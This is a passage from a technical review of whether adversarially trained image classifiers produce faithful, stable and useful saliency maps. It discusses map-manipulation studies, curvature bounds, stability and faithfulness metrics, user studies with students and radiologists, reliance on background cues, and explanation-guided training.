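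Tests without retraining examine the original network directly, but they use pictures unfamiliar to it. When Shah and colleagues left out the retraining, they again found that standard ResNets did badly and robust ones did well. Among fully connected networks, both standard and robust ones did well.

Srinivas and Fleuret, also without retraining, deleted the lowest-ranked pixels from CIFAR-100 pictures and measured how much accuracy remained. The network with the gradient penalty kept more accuracy than the standard one, but it may have done so only because it copes better with deleted pixels. They therefore tested the maps from both networks on the same standard network. The gradient-penalised network's maps still did better than the standard network's own.

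They read this as a sign that the gradient-penalised network's maps are better explanations. But it is strange for a network to be explained better by another network's map than by its own. The simplest reading is that clean maps mark the parts of a picture that are useful to almost any classifier. This information is valuable but not specific to the network being explained. The shape of the deleted areas may also affect the result, since deletions based on a noisy map are scattered across the whole picture.

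BlockMNIST avoids most of these objections, because the location of the class information is known and no retraining is necessary. It shows that a robust network's map can highlight the right object when a standard network's map does not. But it does not show whether a map can distinguish two cues within the same object, as the debate about shape and texture requires. A map that highlighted the edge of every digit would pass the test, even if the network used only the amount of ink.

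### Two networks that use different cues

A decisive test would need robust networks that are known to use different cues in the same pictures. A program could draw objects with a clear outline and a bold surface pattern, both too strong for the permitted attacks to reverse. Only the outline would predict the class in one training set and only the pattern in the other, with the remaining cue random. Researchers would adversarially train one network on each set, using the same design for both, and compare the two networks' saliency maps for new pictures that contain both cues.

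Researchers should first confirm whether each network relies on shape or texture by replacing one cue at a time with that of another class. This would leave no blank pixels, so the images would still resemble the training images and the networks would not need retraining. If the maps are faithful, the map for the network that relies on shape should follow the outline, and the map for the one that relies on texture should cover the textured area. If both maps trace the outline, then outline-like maps are not evidence that a network relies on shape.

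The same swaps could be made in photographs, though less cleanly, by replacing an object's texture or altering its outline. If a robust network's saliency map shows what the network uses, it should predict which of these changes alter the network's label. It should do this better than an edge detector does, and better than the map of another robust network that relies on different cues. Without these two comparisons, a map could score well just by highlighting informative parts of the picture, whether or not the network uses them.

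## How stable the maps are and what people learn from them

A saliency map can mislead even when the network's answer is reliable. Suppose a doctor takes a biopsy where the map is brightest. A second scan looks identical and gets the same diagnosis, but its map is brightest somewhere else. At least one map is a poor guide to the tumour, and the doctor can't tell which from the unchanged diagnosis.

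### Changing the map but not the answer

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that a saliency map can easily be changed without changing the network's label. They searched for the image alterations within an ℓ∞ budget that changed the map most. One version of their attack dimmed the map's brightest pixels, another moved its centre of mass, and a third concentrated the map in a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the third version moved the map's bright area to a cloud above the truck, and the network still labelled the picture correctly.

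They attacked 512 ImageNet photographs, and none of the attacks changed a label or changed the network's confidence much. Random noise disrupted the maps too. When they randomly shifted every colour value up or down by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of each map's 1,000 brightest pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third method, so the instability is a problem even without an attacker.

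Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and gave pictures almost any map they liked. They altered a picture x into x′ by minimising

$$\|h(x')-h_{\text{target}}\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2$$

where h is the map and f is the network's whole output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. In one example, a photograph of a dog got the map of a cat. The attack worked on six kinds of map, and the output typically changed by only about 0.001.

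Ghorbani and colleagues point out that in such cases the gradient maps correctly measure the network's sensitivity at both the original picture and the altered one. The maps differ because the network itself is fragile. If so, training the network differently may help more than improving the formula for drawing maps. Both teams attacked standard networks, so their results don't show whether adversarial training makes maps steadier.

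### Why a gradient can turn quickly

A small change δ to the image changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of how fast each component of the gradient changes as each pixel changes. The map can therefore change quickly only where the function curves sharply. If the output were a weighted sum of the pixels, H would be zero and every image would have the same map.

A function of two pixels shows how this can happen while the output stays the same:

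$$f(x_1,x_2)=s\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$$

The output is constant along any circle around the origin, and the gradient points straight outwards with length s. At (0.1, 0) the gradient is (s, 0), so a map would show only the first pixel. A quarter of the way round the circle, at (0, 0.1), the output is the same but the gradient is (0, s), so the map would show only the second pixel. On a circle ten times larger, a step of the same length along the curve would turn the gradient by only 9 degrees.

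Dombrowski and colleagues proved a general version of this. If n is the gradient scaled to length 1, and p and q are two nearby pictures with the same output, then

$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\;d(p,q)$$

Here d is the distance between the images along the surface of constant output, and λ_max is the largest curvature of that surface. The bound applies to networks with a smoothed version of ReLU, because ordinary ReLU networks have kinks where the curvature has no limit.

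Their remedy is to round off the kinks when computing the map, leaving the network unchanged. This largely restored the original maps of manipulated pictures. SmoothGrad did too, but it takes 10 to 50 times as much computation. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead trains the network to have low curvature, using rounded activations, weight decay and a penalty on the Hessian. The resulting maps stayed almost constant under manipulation.

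Adversarial training does not obviously have the same effect. In the example, halving s halves how much any small attack can change the output, but the gradient still changes direction just as fast. A network can therefore become more robust without its maps becoming more stable.

There is some pressure on curvature too. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, expanded the worst-case loss one term beyond the straight-line approximation:

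$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\nabla_xL\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$$

The last term penalises curvature only in the direction of the attack. It grows with the square of the perturbation budget, so it hardly matters when the budget is small. Experiments therefore have to test whether adversarial training makes saliency maps more stable.

### Sparser maps that may be less stable

Bhusal and colleagues measured this in 2026. They began with a single-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), where H is now an activation function and not the Hessian. Its gradient is H′(w·x)w, and they showed that

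$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\le\sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

so a less curved activation and smaller weights give a steadier gradient. But the gradient in this model is always a multiple of w. The map can become brighter or dimmer, but its pattern cannot change, so the model leaves out the kind of instability that Ghorbani and Dombrowski found.

Their experiments used three measures. One is the Gini index, which is higher for sparser maps. For a map φ with d entries, it is

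$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{|\phi|_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

where |φ|₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest absolute value. The map (0, 0, 0, 1), for example, gives 0.75.

Input-side stability is the structural similarity between a picture's map and the map of a noisy copy with the same label. Relative output stability (ROS) compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores z:

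$$\text{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\big\|\big(\phi(x)-\phi(x')\big)/\phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;\epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The division by φ(x) is pixel by pixel, x′ is any nearby picture with the same label, and ε_min prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a lower value means a more stable map.

The table gives the results for plain gradients, averaged over 1,000 pictures that all three networks labelled correctly.

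| Pictures | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gini | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Gini | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, as expected with ℓ∞ attacks, and worsened ROS on all three collections. Integrated Gradients showed the same pattern. But input-side stability improved, so the adversarially trained networks' maps were more stable under noise.

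The way ROS is calculated could explain why the two stability results seem to conflict. Suppose noise changes a standard network's map by 1.0 and its scores by 0.5, a ratio of 2. If the same noise changes a robust network's map by 0.6 and its scores by 0.2, the ratio is 3. The robust network's map is steadier, but its ROS is worse because its scores are steadier by an even larger factor. Sparse maps are also at a disadvantage, since dividing by φ(x) turns a tiny change in a nearly black pixel into a large relative one. The ROS results therefore show that a robust network's map changes more per unit of change in its scores, but not necessarily more overall.

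The ImageNette results add little. That network was trained with a budget of only 1/255 and steps twice as large as the budget. It labelled just 12.2% of attacked pictures correctly, and its accuracy on unaltered ones fell from 96.3% to 70.8%. The other two networks, trained with a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one for CIFAR-10, were much more robust. They labelled 54.3% of attacked pictures correctly on CIFAR-10 and 67.7% on Fashion-MNIST.

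Bhusal and colleagues' remedy is a small block early in the network that blurs each channel of the signal with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original signal. The block reversed about two thirds of the rise in ROS on Fashion-MNIST but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. Other filters gave uneven results. A median filter improved plain gradients on Fashion-MNIST but raised the ROS of Integrated Gradients from 9.19 to 11.94.

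They checked the maps' faithfulness with ROAD, which replaces the top-ranked pixels with estimates from their neighbours and measures how far the network's performance falls. A higher score means a more faithful map.

| Pictures | Map | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
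| CIFAR-10 | Plain gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | Plain gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Smoothing left faithfulness roughly unchanged overall. The one large gain, for plain gradients on ImageNette, is hard to interpret because Song and colleagues found that ROAD gives blurry maps better scores.

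### Liking a map and learning from it

Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. Each student saw 20 pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a map from each of the three networks, and did not know which network had produced which map. The students rated two statements from 1 to 5: that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification.

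| Network | Sufficient | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial, with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

People clearly prefer the maps of robust networks. But the students trusted the adversarially trained network more even though it was wrong about 20% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with about 9% for the standard network. They might have had good reason to trust it on these particular pictures, but the study did not test whether they could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

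Han and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate maps for 100 pictures of each type, on a scale from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (points to it unmistakably). One of their networks used separate batch normalisation settings, which rescale the signals between layers, for attacked and unaltered pictures. This network was about as accurate as the standard one.

| Pictures | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, two sets of settings |
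|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Even the best averages are below 3, the score for a definite partial match. The ratings also measure how well a map agrees with a radiologist, not how faithful it is to the network. If a network recognised pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map would highlight the label and score 0. Han and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the maps improve diagnosis.

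A better test is whether a map helps people predict what the network will do or notice when it is wrong. Such tests have had mixed results, and apparently none has used adversarially trained networks. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), maps significantly improved people's predictions of a classifier's output, but people were right only 60.7% of the time. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, found that maps helped people catch a network's errors. They had hoped maps would disrupt people's tendency, seen in earlier work, to assume that a network reasons as they do.

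Maps can also make people's judgments worse. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews such experiments, including one in which maps helped people detect wrong predictions but made them worse at judging correct ones. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used maps to judge whether a network relied more on the image or on its caption. They answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

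No one seems to have published a test of this kind with the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks. The closest experiment, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), looked at single units inside a network. People saw artificial pictures, created by following the gradient to make a unit respond strongly or weakly, and then chose which of two photographs would activate the unit more. They did significantly better with a robust ResNet-50 than with a standard one, but even with the robust network, real photographs that activated the unit helped far more than the artificial pictures. People can evidently learn something about the parts of a robust network from its gradients, but this does not show that a saliency map would help them predict the network's labels.

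The maps matter most when a network is right for the wrong reason, because the answer doesn't reveal the problem. A viewer who sees a neat outline may assume that the network relies on the object, an assumption that could be especially risky for robust networks.

### Robust networks and the background

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that adversarial training can make a network rely more on spurious cues, which correlate with a class in the training pictures but do not define it. Backgrounds are the usual example. They analysed a linear model with normally distributed data, but the reason is easier to see in a simpler case.

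Suppose that an object feature and a background feature are both 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A classifier gives the same output whether it puts all its weight on the object or splits the weight equally between the two features. An ℓ2 attack of size ε can shift that output by ε in the first case but only 0.71ε in the second, because the attacker has to divide the perturbation between the two features. Training against ℓ2 attacks therefore favours using the background too.

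An ℓ∞ attack can change both features fully at once, so splitting the weight between them does not help. But if the background feature is three times as large, running from −3 to 3, a weight of one third on the background alone gives the same output and reduces the shift in the output to ε/3. Training against ℓ∞ attacks should therefore encourage reliance on the background only when the background cue is larger than the object cue.

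Moayeri and colleagues tested this on 20 ImageNet networks, which were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained with five ℓ2 and five ℓ∞ budgets each. In one test, they replaced the background of each object with one from another picture of either the same class or a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two measures how much a network depends on a matching background. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger difference than the standard networks. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost about 18.9% of its accuracy when the background didn't match, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

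Moayeri and colleagues also tested the networks on pictures of water birds and land birds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using a training set in which 95% of the pictures showed the bird in its usual surroundings. All the ℓ2-trained networks and 60% of the ℓ∞-trained ones lost more accuracy than the standard network when birds appeared in the wrong surroundings.

Lower general accuracy probably does not explain these results. Robust networks kept about the same proportion of their ordinary accuracy as standard networks did on pictures with noise, blur and similar damage, which leaves the background in place. They kept a smaller proportion than standard networks on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so backgrounds may not be the whole cause.

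This complicates the view that robust networks rely on shape. Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of 74% in a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5, which has the same design and budget as the network that lost so much accuracy on mismatched backgrounds. Cue-conflict pictures cannot reveal reliance on the background, because the background has the same texture as the object. Moayeri and colleagues did not compare saliency maps, so it is unclear whether a viewer could have noticed this reliance from the networks' maps.

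### Telling the network where to look

If adversarial training does not make a network use the right features, one could add that requirement to the training. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a map can be perfectly stable under attack and still show that the network relies on a misleading region. Their method trains the network with PGD attacks and penalises maps that change under attack or differ from a guide picture. It uses coarse Grad-CAM maps rather than input gradients.

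The guide is meant to mark the relevant region, but by default it is a greyscale copy of the photograph. It gives a white wall more weight than a black dog in front of it, so it is a doubtful way to direct a network towards the object.

They trained ResNet-50s on eight collections of photographs, four of them from wildlife cameras. The full method was far more robust than the earlier methods they tested. On one collection it labelled 55.7% of attacked pictures correctly, while none of the earlier methods reached 8%. But the version without the guide was about equally robust, and more robust on five of the eight collections, so the robustness did not come from the guide.

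The guide did not reliably improve the maps either. In one test, the researchers removed the regions a map marked as important and measured how much the class probability fell. The guided networks did better than the unguided ones on four of the eight collections. In the reverse test, which kept only the marked regions, they did better on two.

Guides labelled by people were more useful than greyscale ones. Switching to them raised accuracy from 39.0% to 45.4% and from 46.6% to 56.8% on two datasets that the networks had not trained on. Getting a robust network to use the relevant part of a picture may therefore still require someone to mark that part by hand, which is the work the greyscale guide was designed to avoid.
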